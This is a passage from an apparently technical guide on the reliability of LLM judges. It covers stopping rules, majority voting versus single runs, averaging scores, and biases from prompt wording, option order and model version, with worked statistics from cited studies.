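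Zhu and Zhang also recommend simulating the planned stability test after the pilot and before the main study, once for a sufficiently stable judge model and once for one that is too unstable. The stable judge should pass at least 90% of the time and the unstable one at most 10%. The researcher should fix the number of runs, the rule for combining them and the pass mark only after the simulation meets both targets. Zhu and Zhang base this advice on their own experience of setting two pass marks without a pilot and missing both. A later pilot, which cost three yuan, showed that one of the marks was unreachable, but by then the project had made 52,988 requests.

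### Stopping when the label is clear

A fixed number of runs uses as much computation on an item that always gets the same label as on one whose labels split 55–45. Yagubyan suggests screening every item with 5 to 10 runs and giving the unclear ones 20 to 50. Other methods apply a stopping rule after each run.

Checking for significance repeatedly makes a false positive more likely. If a researcher applies an ordinary 5% significance test after every run and stops at the first positive result, the test will eventually come out positive even for an item that the model splits evenly. *BARS* (2026) compares several stopping rules, including a popular one that stops when the last few answers are identical. That rule's error rate depends on the item. Suppose a researcher stops at three identical labels in a row and keeps that label. If the modal label has probability 0.6, the rule stops after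 6.6 runs on average and returns another label 27% of the time. At probability 0.9, the rule would almost always return the modal label, but the researcher can't tell from three matching labels which kind of item it is.

Ota, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *CITE*, describe a rule that keeps its error rate however often the researcher checks. It works like a bet. The researcher names a target label in advance and starts with an imaginary stake of 1. Each run that returns the target multiplies the stake by 1 + λ, and each run that returns the rival label multiplies it by 1 − λ, where λ is a number between 0 and 1. After *N* runs for the target and *M* for the rival, the stake is

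*E* = (1 + λ)^*N* · (1 − λ)^*M*

If the target is no more probable than its rival, the bet is not in the researcher's favour, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The researcher can therefore check the stake after every run and stop once it reaches 20, with at most a 5% risk of wrongly certifying the target as the modal label. With two labels and λ = 0.5, eight matching runs are enough, since 1.5⁸ is 25.6. If one run gives the rival label, the total number of runs needed rises to 11, and if two do, it rises to 13.

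The full method averages over several values of λ because the best value depends on the gap between the labels, which is unknown. It also allows for answers that have not appeared yet, which matters for open questions. When a judge model chooses from a fixed list of labels, the target only has to win its bet against every other label on the list.

If the researcher chooses the target by looking at which label is ahead, every label has a chance to win by luck. A simple solution is to use the label from the first run as the target and test it only on later runs.

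Ota and colleagues tried the method on decisions about emergency-room patients by Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model. It certified the target in at least 98% of cases, after about 12 runs on average. But the number of runs needed is roughly proportional to one over the square of the gap between the two leading labels, and in simulations with near-ties the method rarely reached a decision within the budget. A certificate also shows only that a label is the model's most probable one, not that it is correct.

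For scores and pass rates, *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) proposes stopping on each item once its estimate is precise or stable enough. In tests with 200 items and ten planned trials per item, this removed 57% to 97% of the trials across nine settings, and the overall conclusions were equivalent to those of the full runs. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of more efficient evaluation methods, points out that the savings from such methods depend on difficulty. They will save little on a dataset made up mostly of close calls.

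### More runs or more items

When the goal is a figure for the whole dataset, the researcher can spend the same budget on repeating items or on adding new ones. For the average score of *m* randomly chosen items with *n* runs each, the variance of the estimate is

σ²ᵢₜₑₘ / *m* + σ²ₙₒᵢₛₑ / (*m* · *n*)

With a fixed budget of *m* · *n* calls, the second term stays the same however the researcher divides the calls between items and runs. The first term shrinks only with more items, so one run per item is best. With 600 calls and the variances from the six texts, scoring 600 items once gives a standard error of 0.07, while scoring 120 items five times gives 0.12. If the researcher has already scored every item and can't add more, only repeat runs can make the dataset's average more precise.

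The lecture-board study had more than 130,000 sets of scores but only 56 courses. Its main result was a correlation of 0.43 between a course's readability score and students' ratings of clarity. With 56 courses, that correlation has a standard error of about 0.11. Scoring each picture 500 times instead of 50 would hardly change that standard error. Hirschenberger and colleagues found nearly the same correlation using even one picture per lecture.

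New prompts and judge models can also be a better use of calls than repeats. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) studied a multiple-choice benchmark, which needs no judge model, and roughly halved the error by moving calls to new items and prompt wordings. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) collected 373,019 ratings from nine judge models and found that adding a third judge stabilized the ranking of chatbots more than doubling the number of items did. Repeating one judge under one prompt can't reveal or reduce the variation between prompts or between judges.

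The best division changes when the statistic is instability itself. Nowak (2025), in *Estimating the Self-Consistency of LLMs*, considers the average probability that a run departs from an item's modal label, which is the true value behind the mean flip rate. With *m* items, *n* runs per item and two possible labels, the expected squared error of the estimate is at most

1/(8*m*) + 1/(π*n*) + 1/(2*mn*)

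The first term comes from having only a sample of items. The second comes from the downward bias of flip rates measured on few runs, which adding items does not remove. For a budget of *B* calls, the bound is smallest at

*m* = √(π*B*/8) and *n* = √(8*B*/π)

so 1,000 calls would go to about 20 items with 50 runs each.

That number of repeats is unusually large because the calculation assumes the worst case, in which every item splits evenly. Real datasets contain many stable items, for which the bias is small. The bound is also loose, since at 1,000 calls it guarantees only that the typical error is below about 0.11, on a quantity that can't exceed 0.5.

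Pairwise agreement doesn't have this bias, so researchers who use it need only two runs per item. The same 1,000 calls would then cover 500 items, with a standard error of at most 0.022. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for its own measure. At a fixed budget, repeated runs don't reduce ordinary call noise but do reduce noise that enters the measure as a square.

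### Near-ties

Zhu and Zhang's simulation shows that adding runs can do little to stabilize a ranking when the items barely differ. They wanted a judge model to rank four solutions to the same problem by their probability of being correct, with a median rank correlation of at least 0.90 between repeated rankings. Their method reached only 0.40 even after a redesign, so they simulated replacing each probability with the average of many yes-or-no answers, running 500 simulations for each design.

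| Answers per measurement | Total calls | Standard error at a probability of one half | Median rank correlation | Simulations that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 11,968 | 0.157 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 100 | 149,600 | 0.050 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 500 | 748,000 | 0.022 | 0.57 | 0 |

The sampling error fell sevenfold, as the square-root rule predicts, but was still far larger than the typical gap of 0.0000000003 between the two closest solutions. If their probabilities were near one half, separating them would take more than 10¹⁹ answers for each. About a third of the groups contained exact ties, which no number of answers can put in order. The simulation treated the model's recorded probabilities as the true ones, so it is a planning calculation and not an experiment. A modest error in those probabilities would not change the result.

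More runs look much more useful for Zhu and Zhang's other task, in which a judge model ranked ten solutions in a single reply. Two single rankings were identical about 80% of the time. In a simulation based on how far the rankings had moved between runs, two independent Borda counts matched exactly 94% of the time when each combined three runs, 98% with five and 99.9% with nine. These figures would be too optimistic for a list in which the same two neighbours swap places in half of the runs, because either order would remain equally likely however many runs were combined. Zhu and Zhang advise measuring the gaps in a pilot and deciding in advance how to exclude pairs from the stability test if they are too close for the judge model to separate.

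## Does combining runs make labels more accurate, or only more repeatable?

A majority vote over repeated runs makes each item's reference label more likely to be its modal label, the one the judge model is most likely to return. This makes the reference label more repeatable, but more accurate only on items where the modal label is correct. On other items, voting removes the correct answers that a single run would occasionally give.

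If there are two possible labels and a single run labels an item correctly with probability *q*, a majority vote of three runs is correct with probability 3*q*² − 2*q*³. The vote raises the chance of a correct label from 80% to 89.6% when *q* = 0.8, but lowers it from 20% to 10.4% when *q* = 0.2. It makes no difference when *q* is 0, 0.5 or 1.

The accuracy of single runs on a dataset is the average of *q* over its items, and very different datasets can have the same average:

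| Dataset | One run | Three runs | Five runs | Very many runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every item has *q* = 0.8 | 80% | 89.6% | 94.2% | 100% |
| Four fifths of items are always right, the rest always wrong | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Two thirds of items are always right, the rest have *q* = 0.4 | 80% | 78.4% | 77.2% | 66.7% |

In the second dataset the runs never disagree, so voting changes no labels. In the third dataset, the model is right slightly less than half the time on one-third of the items, and adding more votes gradually makes all of those labels wrong. Someone who knows only that single runs are 80% accurate can't tell which row applies.

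With three or more labels, the correct one can win the vote even if its probability on each run is below one half. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that, as the number of votes grows, the correct answer almost always gets more votes than any less probable wrong answer. A correct label with probability 0.4 therefore wins in the long run against two wrong labels with probability 0.3 each, but loses if one wrong label has probability 0.5.

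Accuracy can also rise at first and then fall as runs are added. Liu (2026), in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, works out every shape the accuracy curve can take with two labels. Adding two runs to an odd number changes the result only if the leading label was one vote ahead and both new runs go against it. This becomes rare sooner for clear items than for items closer to an even split. In one of Liu's examples, the chance that a run is right (*q*) is 0.8 for 60% of the items and 0.3 for the other 40%. A single run is right 60% of the time, three runs 62.4% and five runs 63.0%. After that, the losses on the second group outweigh the gains on the first, and accuracy falls back toward 60%.

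Liu cites other researchers' findings that GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiple-choice physics questions first rose and then fell with more votes, and that GPT-4-Turbo became slightly less accurate as a judge. A pilot that compares one run with three can't establish how accurate the labels would be with 20.

### Estimating the gain from two runs

Liu's paper on two calls shows that a researcher can learn a lot about voting by running the judge model just twice on items with known answers. Suppose they do this with 1,000 items, each with two possible labels. Both runs are right on 720 items, exactly one is right on 200, and both are wrong on 80. Single runs are then right (720 + 100) / 1,000 = 82% of the time.

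The accuracy of a three-run vote is

3 × (share of items with two runs right) − 2 × (share of items with three runs right)

where each share is what the researcher would expect from that number of runs. The first share is 0.72. The researcher has no third run and so can't observe the second, but the counts from two runs confine it to between 0.632 and 0.664. A three-run vote would therefore be right between 83.1% and 89.6% of the time.

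Both ends of the range are possible:

- Accuracy is 83.1% if about 40% of the items have *q* = 0.56 and the rest are always right. The unstable items are then close to coin tosses, and three votes barely help them.
- Accuracy is 89.6% if about 7% of the items are always wrong and the rest have *q* = 0.88. Most errors are then occasional slips, which voting corrects.

Liu proves that, for a judge model that is right more than half the time, three votes are guaranteed to beat one exactly when pairs with one right answer are more than twice as common as pairs with two wrong answers. The condition holds here because 200 pairs have one right answer and only 80 have two wrong answers. If the counts had been 750 pairs with two right answers, 140 with one and 110 with none, single-run accuracy would still have been 82%, but three-vote accuracy could have been anywhere from 80.4% to 87.8%, so voting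 might have made the labels less accurate.

The guarantee applies to the true rates, and counts from 1,000 items only estimate them. In the example, the margin of 40 items (200 minus 160) has a standard error of about 23, so another 1,000 items might well fail the condition. Liu's method allows for this by calculating the range for all the true rates consistent with the counts.

The two runs must also be sampled separately. In one test, Liu had a cache serve each reply three times, so the first two replies always agreed. This shrank the estimated range to a single point, but the accuracy with more votes differed from that point by up to 0.78 percentage points.

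A researcher can estimate a rougher limit on how much voting changes accuracy without known answers, and so before paying for any human labels. When two runs disagree on an item with two possible labels, exactly one of them is right. A three-run vote can't change accuracy by more than half the rate at which two runs disagree. If two runs of a judge model disagree on 6% of items, the vote can raise or lower accuracy by at most 3 percentage points.

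### How much voting helped in practice

Liu tested three small open-weight models (Llama 3.1-8B, Phi-4-mini and Qwen2.5-7B) on two yes-or-no tasks. In one, the model decided whether two questions ask the same thing, and in the other, whether a sentence answers a question. Each model labelled 8,192 items per task five times, at temperatures of 0.2, 1 and 2.

Across these 18 settings, five votes changed accuracy by −0.10 to +2.57 percentage points. Qwen was the most accurate model on both tasks and gained at most 0.17 points. At temperature 0.2 on the second task, its first two runs disagreed on only 51 of the 8,192 items, so three votes could correct almost no errors. A difficulty model that Liu fitted to the first two runs predicted the accuracy of three and five votes to within about 0.2 points on average.

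Liu also chose two noisier settings in advance and tested them on new items. In the first, Llama compared longer questions at temperature 2. In the second, Phi answered at temperature 2, with the prompt's wording drawn at random for every run. From two runs alone, Liu predicted with 95% confidence that three votes would gain at least 0.70 points in the first setting and 0.72 in the second. After a third run on 1,024 of the items in each setting, the measured gains were 3.22 and 4.65 points.

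These gains are relative to single runs in the same noisy settings. With random wordings, Phi's three-run vote was right on 81.15% of items, but a single run with one plain wording was right on 84.28% of the same items.

Voting can also change which judge model is most accurate. With one run on the second task, Phi at temperature 2 was 0.86 points less accurate than Llama at temperature 0.2, but with five runs it was 1.04 points more accurate. Anyone who plans to combine runs by voting should therefore compare judge models after voting.

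Haldar and Hockenmaier found that voting consistently improved accuracy when their three models checked summaries against news articles. The figures below are balanced accuracies, which average accuracy on consistent summaries and accuracy on inconsistent ones.

| Judge model | Single run (average of three) | Majority of three runs | One run without sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
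| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

The vote added 2.3, 2.5 and 1.2 points, with the smallest gain for Qwen, the most stable of the three models. For DeepSeek and Qwen, the vote was more accurate than the best of the three single runs, so luck in choosing a run can't explain their improvement.

### Correlated errors

The majority vote of a large group is nearly always right if the voters are independent and each is right more than half the time. Repeated runs of a model are independent on any given item, but their errors are correlated across a dataset. Some items are harder for the model than others, so a run is more likely to be wrong on an item that another run got wrong.

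Let ρ be the correlation between two runs' correctness on the same item. ρ is 0 if every item has the same *q*, and 1 if every item is either always right or always wrong. In the 1,000-item example, it is 0.32.

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) measured ρ by running judge models repeatedly at temperature 0.7. On LLMBar, a set of 419 deliberately misleading pairs of answers, ρ was between 0.944 and 0.972 for Alibaba's Qwen3 models and between 0.664 and 0.706 for models from the company MiniMax.

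They then used ρ to predict the accuracy of votes, assuming that *q* follows a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. If single runs have accuracy *p*, this assumption implies that a three-run vote gains

*p*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1) × (1 − ρ)² / (1 + ρ)

For a judge model that is right 80% of the time, the gain shrinks quickly as the correlation grows:

| Correlation ρ | Gain from three votes (percentage points) |
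|---|---|
| 0 | 9.6 |
| 0.3 | 3.6 |
| 0.68 | 0.6 |
| 0.95 | 0.01 |

The predictions fitted well, with a median error of 0.8 points on LLMBar and 0.4 on a second benchmark, PandaLM. Predictions that assumed independent errors were off by 7.8 and 9.3 points. However, the formula predicts a gain whenever *p* is above one half and ρ is below 1, so it can't be used to identify datasets on which voting lowers accuracy.

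In the example Yang and colleagues report in detail, the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B on LLMBar was 0.463 with one run, 0.475 with three and 0.482 with five. The gain from one run to five is about eight items. The single-run score matches the model's score in a separate test at temperature 0.1, so some of the gain may come from the change in temperature. The next larger model, Qwen3-4B, scored 0.617 with a single run.

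A common formula converts correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective votes = *R* / (1 + (*R* − 1)ρ)

Five runs with ρ = 0.95 are worth 1.04 independent votes, and five with ρ = 0.68 are worth 1.34.

Using different models reduces the correlation between their errors but doesn't eliminate it. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten open-weight judges had an average error correlation of 0.206, which made them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. This was true even when all ten agreed, because the correlation affects correct votes as well as wrong ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the panel was 8 to 22 points less accurate than independent judges would have been and did not meaningfully beat its best single member.

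A mixed panel can still be useful when its members make different mistakes. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) compared models' decisions with experts' decisions about which content broke a platform's rules. A majority vote of three different models found more of the violations than single models did, and wrongly flagged less of the permitted content. Its F1 score, which combines finding violations and avoiding false alarms, was 1.8 points below a single trained human reviewer's in one policy area and 0.6 points below in another.

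### Hard questions and strong models

Voting can make a correct answer less likely on most questions and still raise average accuracy. This happened on Bahuguna's 198 four-option science questions with Qwen2.5-7B and a second small model, Llama-3-8B. Compared with a single answer, a vote of 64 answers lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Yet overall accuracy rose from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

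Losses were more common than gains, but many could only be small. A question that the model answers correctly 10% of the time, for example, can lose at most 10 points. The largest gains were 66 points for one model and 70 for the other. Gains this large are possible because, with four options, the correct answer can be the most likely one even at a probability of 0.3, and a vote over many runs then selects it nearly every time.

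The average gain was also inconsistent. On the 151 questions Bahuguna had set aside for the main test, Qwen's accuracy was 31.8% with or without voting. Qwen's results are more informative than Llama's because Llama's single answers were barely better than guessing.

Agreement among runs was a poor guide here to whether the vote was right. When at least three quarters of a model's answers to a question matched, the most frequent answer was right 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama. Bahuguna also tried stopping after eight answers if at least six agreed, and otherwise taking all 64. This used 29% to 37% fewer answers than always taking 64, with almost the same accuracy.

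Voting corrects fewer errors in stronger models because they make few errors and tend to repeat them. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) sampled five answers to each question from the American law school admission test. On a set of 1,037 questions, frontier models gave the same answer all five times on 89% to 95% of them, and when they were wrong they typically chose the same wrong answer every time. For GPT-5, voting corrected 18 answers and made no correct answers wrong. Small models gave the same answer all five times on only 35% to 45% of the questions, and voting raised their accuracy by 3.9 to 4.9 percentage points. For one 7-billion-parameter model, voting corrected 98 answers but made 58 correct answers wrong.

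*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) separates two opposing effects of reasoning. Reasoning makes a model's wrong answers more alike, which makes it harder for the correct answer to win a vote. But it also makes wrong answers rarer, so fewer questions depend on the vote. Going from one sample to eight appeared to help models without reasoning three times as much as models with it.

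Most of these results come from exam questions, and few studies measure how voting affects the accuracy of the strongest judge models of 2026. However, the stability of these models limits how much voting can change their accuracy. In tests by Norman and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 had an alpha of 0.974 between runs on JudgeBench at temperature 0. If its two verdicts were about equally common and it rarely declared a tie, two runs would disagree on about 1.3% of the pairs. Taking the majority verdict of three runs could then change its accuracy by at most 0.7 percentage points.

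### Averaging scores

For numeric scores, averaging removes random noise but not a consistent tendency to score too high or too low. If an item's long-run average score differs from the correct score by a bias *b*, and single runs vary around that average with variance σ², the mean of *R* runs has an expected squared error of

*b*² + σ² / *R*

Suppose a judge model scores an item one point too high on average, with a standard deviation of half a point across runs. Averaging five runs lowers the expected squared error from 1.25 to 1.05, but averaging more runs cannot bring it below 1 because the one-point bias remains.

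Huang and Zhou (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, illustrate both parts of this. They had GPT-4o-mini, at temperature 0.3, score machine-learning conference submissions from 1 to 10 based on the title and abstract. They compared its scores with the average scores of human reviewers, and counted a score of 6 or more as "accept". For 230 papers, they averaged up to five runs.

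| Measure | 1 run | 2 runs | 3 runs | 4 runs | 5 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with human scores | 0.396 | 0.460 | 0.460 | 0.446 | 0.482 |
| Kappa, accepting at 6 or more | 0.046 | 0.046 | 0.046 | 0.052 | 0.046 |
| Kappa, with an adjusted cut-off | 0.288 | 0.349 | 0.322 | 0.251 | 0.296 |

Averaging improved the ranking of the papers, and most of that improvement came with the second run. Some of it may have come from breaking ties. In one set of single runs on 232 papers, the model used only five different scores, and 87 papers tied for the highest.

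The accept-or-reject decisions at the fixed cut-off did not improve. The model's scores were 2.1 points too high on average and almost all were between 6 and 8, so it accepted nearly every paper. In a larger test on 11,513 papers, three scores for the same paper had an average standard deviation of about 0.2 points. This noise was small compared with the bias, so removing all of it by averaging would still have left most of the weak papers above the cut-off.

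Moving the cut-off had a much larger effect. For the last row, Huang and Zhou chose a cut-off that made the model's rejection rate about the same as the rate based on human scores. With a single run, this raised kappa from 0.046 to 0.288. Further runs had no clear effect, since kappa rose with the second run and then fell, and chance could explain these changes. With 230 papers, each value has a standard error of about 0.06. Setting the cut-off this way requires an estimate of how many papers deserve rejection, which would normally come from a sample of human labels.

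Averaging can therefore improve an evaluation that depends only on the order of items, even when the scores are very inaccurate. This also applies to choosing the best of several answers, as Lail and Markham did with the average of eight scores, because adding the same amount to every answer's score doesn't change which one scores highest.

### One run at temperature 0 or several sampled runs

If the judge model replies with only a label, a single run at temperature 0 returns its most probable label, apart from any numerical variation on the server. A vote over very many sampled runs would settle on the same label, so voting is unlikely to improve accuracy. Both methods make mistakes on items where the most probable label is wrong.

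Liu's experiments come close to this case. The models answered yes or no without reasoning first, and the lowest temperature was 0.2. The table compares one run at that temperature with five votes at temperature 1. The second column adds Liu's measured gains to single-run accuracies calculated from slightly different sets of runs, so its figures could be off by a few tenths of a point.

| Task and model | One run at temperature 0.2 | Five votes at temperature 1 |
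|---|---|---|
| Same question? Llama | 65.3% | 64.1% |
| Same question? Phi | 70.6% | 70.6% |
| Same question? Qwen | 81.2% | 81.2% |
| Sentence answers question? Llama | 80.7% | 80.1% |
| Sentence answers question? Phi | 83.0% | 82.7% |
| Sentence answers question? Qwen | 84.2% | 84.2% |

The single run was about as accurate as the vote, or slightly more so, in all six comparisons. Raising the temperature created errors, and voting removed some of them. The effect was largest when Llama compared questions. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 2 lowered its single-run accuracy by about 5 points, and voting over five runs recovered about half of that. A large gain from voting may therefore only mean that the temperature was too high for single runs.

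A vote can beat a single run without sampling (temperature 0) when the model reasons before it answers, because the single run's one line of reasoning may lead to an unusual label. In Haldar and Hockenmaier's tests, a vote of three beat a single run without sampling by 3.0 points for DeepSeek and 1.4 for Qwen, both reasoning models. Llama also gained 3.0 points, which this explanation doesn't predict, since the prompt asked for a single number and Llama has no built-in reasoning. But Llama's accuracy varied much more between runs than the other two models' did, with a standard deviation of 2.1 points, so its result is the least certain.

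In Haldar and Hockenmaier's results, a judge model run without sampling was about as accurate as any single sampled run, and the vote was more accurate than both. Without sampling, the models were 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2 points less accurate than an average sampled run, but these gaps are no larger than the usual differences between sampled runs. The results therefore don't establish the paper's conclusion that switching off sampling makes a judge model less accurate.

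For scores on a scale, a third option is to average the possible scores, weighted by their token probabilities. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* found this mean better than the temperature-0 answer whether the judge model scored answers separately, in pairs or in lists. If the model doesn't reason first, the mean takes only one call instead of repeated runs.

If a judge model always reasons and doesn't accept a temperature setting, the only choice is between one sampled run and several. Running it twice on a few hundred items with known answers will often show whether voting could correct any errors. If the two runs are usually wrong on the same items, a clearer rubric, a better cut-off or a different judge model is more promising than extra runs.

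## What can still be wrong with a combined label used as ground truth?

Repeated runs show how much a label varies when the request stays the same. The prompt wording, option order, model and model version are the same in every run, so any error they cause recurs in every run. Five runs can all agree on a label that the same model would not have given if the researcher had worded one sentence of the prompt differently.

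The essay scores that Sunkavalli collected show how much repetition leaves untouched. On the 977 Brazilian essays, marked out of 1,000, the 12 models' scores varied for these reasons:

| Source of variation | Share of the variance |
|---|---|
| Differences between essays and their topics | 60.2% |
| Some models are harsher than others | 16.7% |
| Models disagree about particular essays or topics | 15.3% |
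| The same model scores the same essay differently from run to run | 7.8% |

Repeating a call reduces only the figure in the last row. By these figures, one run of a randomly chosen model is typically 98 points from the average of all such models, and the mean of five runs is still 90 points away. Averaging one run from each of five different models reduces the distance to 44 points. Even the average of all the models can be wrong, and on these essays it was about 88 points below the human scores.

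### The wording of the prompt

For *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026), Jingyuan Liu wrote 20 versions of one instruction, ten formal and ten conversational. GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B, both run at temperature 0, used each version to sort 500 questions by the kind of answer they call for, such as a number, a place or a person. GPT-4o mini's accuracy ranged from 54.6% with its worst wording to 80.8% with its best, and Llama's ranged from 39.2% to 75.6%.

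Liu found that with GPT-4o mini, two wordings gave the same label to 71% of the questions on average. Liu then took majority votes over three, five and ten wordings. Two five-wording votes agreed on almost 90% of the questions, and two ten-wording votes on about 95%. Accuracy also rose by about 9% with ten wordings. Agreement would probably be below 95% with wordings written by someone else, because one person wrote all 20 wordings and two random sets of ten drawn from them share five on average.

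Wording seemed to matter less on a second task, in which the models rated 1,200 political claims on a six-level scale of truthfulness. GPT-4o mini's average closeness to the official ratings stayed between 0.755 and 0.770, where 1 is a perfect match. Liu concludes that a model is steadier when it can rely on factual knowledge. But the closeness score gives partial credit for near misses, and an average can hide changes in individual labels. When Liu counted only exact matches, pairs of wordings produced the same label for only 46% to 71% of the claims, and about 30% of the labels matched the official ratings.

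Some of the disagreement between wordings may be ordinary run-to-run variation, which can occur even at temperature 0. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of 880 items with two wordings each, warns that a simple count of changed verdicts includes both this variation and the effect of wording. A researcher can separate them by running each wording at least twice and comparing disagreement between runs of the same wording with disagreement between different wordings.

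*AgentJudgeBench* (2026) compared how the prompt and sampling temperature affect Qwen3-32B's judgments of AI agents' tool use. Replacing a structured rubric with a one-sentence instruction lowered agreement with the correct verdicts by 4.8 to 6.5 percentage points. Varying the temperature between 0.3 and 1 changed agreement by at most 0.6 points. On a second set of agents' outputs, the rubric helped less, and on the hard tasks it was slightly worse than the single sentence. *AgentJudgeBench* treats the 0.6 points as an upper limit on run-to-run variation, but many individual verdicts could change between runs without moving average agreement much.

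### The order of the options

Suppose a judge model picks whichever answer comes first with probability 0.8, regardless of quality. If answer A comes first in every run, a majority vote over five runs returns A 94% of the time, usually by a clear margin. If half of the runs show B first, the votes split about evenly, which reveals the bias.

A common rule, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends, is to run each pair in both orders and record a tie if the verdict changes. Verdicts that change tend to be less accurate. For the four judges in *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), the original verdict matched the correct answer on 60% to 69% of pairs where the verdict stayed the same after a swap, and on 47% to 51% of pairs where it changed.

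Recording a tie when the two orders disagree can also discard a correct judgment. In *Tampered ML* (2026), models compared a research design with a copy that contained a planted flaw, and some chose the sound design in one order and the flawed one in the other. When Claude Opus 4.6 did this, its explanation for the correct choice identified the planted flaw 92% of the time, according to a second model that knew the flaw. For pairs like these, reading the two explanations is more useful than adding runs.

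Many recent models have little position bias. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found no position bias that met its threshold in five language models from 2026, though it did find one in eight of the decision models it tested. All five language models still had a verbosity bias: extra length affected their verdicts, and swapping the order does not correct for that. Some models still in use have a strong position bias. *BayesJudge* examined 908 comparisons in which Claude Haiku 4.5 did not choose the same summary after the order was swapped. The model chose whichever summary came second both times in 794 of them, and whichever came first both times in only one.

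How the verdict is read can exaggerate order bias. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, found that on 12% to 49% of pairs, three Qwen3 models did not begin their reply with a verdict. For those pairs, a program that took the verdict from the first token's probabilities picked whichever answer was shown first. Researchers should measure order effects on complete replies.

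### The version and the choice of model

Sunkavalli also compared five pairs of older and newer models on the same Brazilian essays, following a plan written before the data collection. Every upgrade changed the average score by more than chance would explain:

| Older and newer model | Change in average score (0–1,000) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
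| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

If a school scored one year's essays with Sonnet 4.5 and the next year's with Sonnet 4.6, students would appear to have dropped 133 points even if they wrote just as well. The previous Sonnet upgrade shifted scores in the opposite direction, so nobody could have used it to predict this drop. The differences may partly come from the software of the hosting platform that ran all the models.

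Scoring a small, fixed set of essays with both versions can detect such shifts. Twenty essays would have been enough to detect each of the four larger changes at least 86% of the time, but detecting the 19-point change would have taken about 100. Keeping the old version isn't always possible. The provider withdrew Sonnet 4 after it had scored the Brazilian essays but before it could score the American ones.

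Models of the same generation also disagree. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), every pair of models, including pairs from the same family, gave conflicting safety labels to 10% to 20% of the items. For numeric scores, correlation with human ratings can completely fail to reflect differences in harshness. All 12 of Sunkavalli's judges had correlations between 0.47 and 0.56 with the human scores, but their average scores ranged from 30 points above the human average to 189 below it.

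Human scores for a sample of essays can correct part of this error. With a sample of 100, subtracting each model's average offset reduced the typical error on other essays from 191 points to 160. The remaining error came mostly from disagreements about individual essays, which can't be removed by applying the same correction to every essay.

### What to vary between runs

A combined label reflects the conditions the researcher sampled. Combining five identical calls estimates the rating one model produces under one prompt. Combining five wordings estimates its rating under a typical wording from that set, and combining five models estimates the rating most of those models produce.

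It makes sense to vary the arbitrary parts of a prompt across runs. The order of two answers is almost always arbitrary, so half of the runs should use each order. Wording is also arbitrary as long as the meaning stays the same. A vote over two definitions of hate speech would mix answers to two different questions, so the definition should stay fixed. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) is stricter about wording. It counts typos, line breaks and a few synonyms as minor variations, but treats a fully reworded prompt as a new measuring instrument that needs its own reliability test.

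The model version should usually stay fixed within a dataset. An average over Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 would not describe either model, and nobody could reproduce it after one of them is withdrawn. When a researcher varies something, every item should get the same set of variations. Otherwise two identical texts can receive different labels because one got stricter prompt wordings.

Using several models makes the label less dependent on one company's training, but the label can still differ from human judgment. Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026), in *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, labelled nearly 98,000 posts about the 2024 US election by majority vote of three models. They compared such votes with the majority labels of human annotators on a sample of 1,000 posts. For conspiracy content, the average kappa was 0.75 between two models and 0.62 between the models' vote and the human majority.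 For satire, the figures were 0.53 and 0.23, so agreement between models greatly overstates how well the satire labels match human opinion.

### Clearer rubrics

*Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, October 2026) tested clarifying rubrics as a response to disagreement among judge models, using five judges that included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. Han and Kim split each rubric into separate clauses and found the ones on which the judges disagreed most. Claude Opus 5.5 then rewrote those clauses using examples of the disagreements and the judges' explanations, without access to human labels. As a control, it rewrote an equal number of other clauses.

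On summaries from SummEval, Krippendorff's alpha between the judges rose from 0.577 to 0.646, whereas it was 0.572 after the control edits. Agreement with expert ratings did not detectably change (Kendall's tau was 0.501 before and 0.494 after). On medical conversations and a set of chatbot dialogues, neither kind of agreement improved enough to meet the criteria Han and Kim had set in advance.

Han and Kim's explanation is that an unclear clause can be read in several ways, and the editor can't determine which reading the human experts used. If it picks a different one, the judges agree on the wrong reading. The new rubric also didn't make every judge more consistent. On the summaries, the share of scores that differed between repeated runs fell from 24.6% to 21.4% for GPT-6 Luna but rose from 8.6% to 11.3% for Claude Opus 5.5.

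One rubric had a criterion that was met only if the response did not ask the user for more information. In a preliminary check, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that a response had asked for more information, but then marked the criterion as met. GPT-6 Luna also marked it as met. If the double negative causes this error in most runs, a majority vote will also produce the wrong label.

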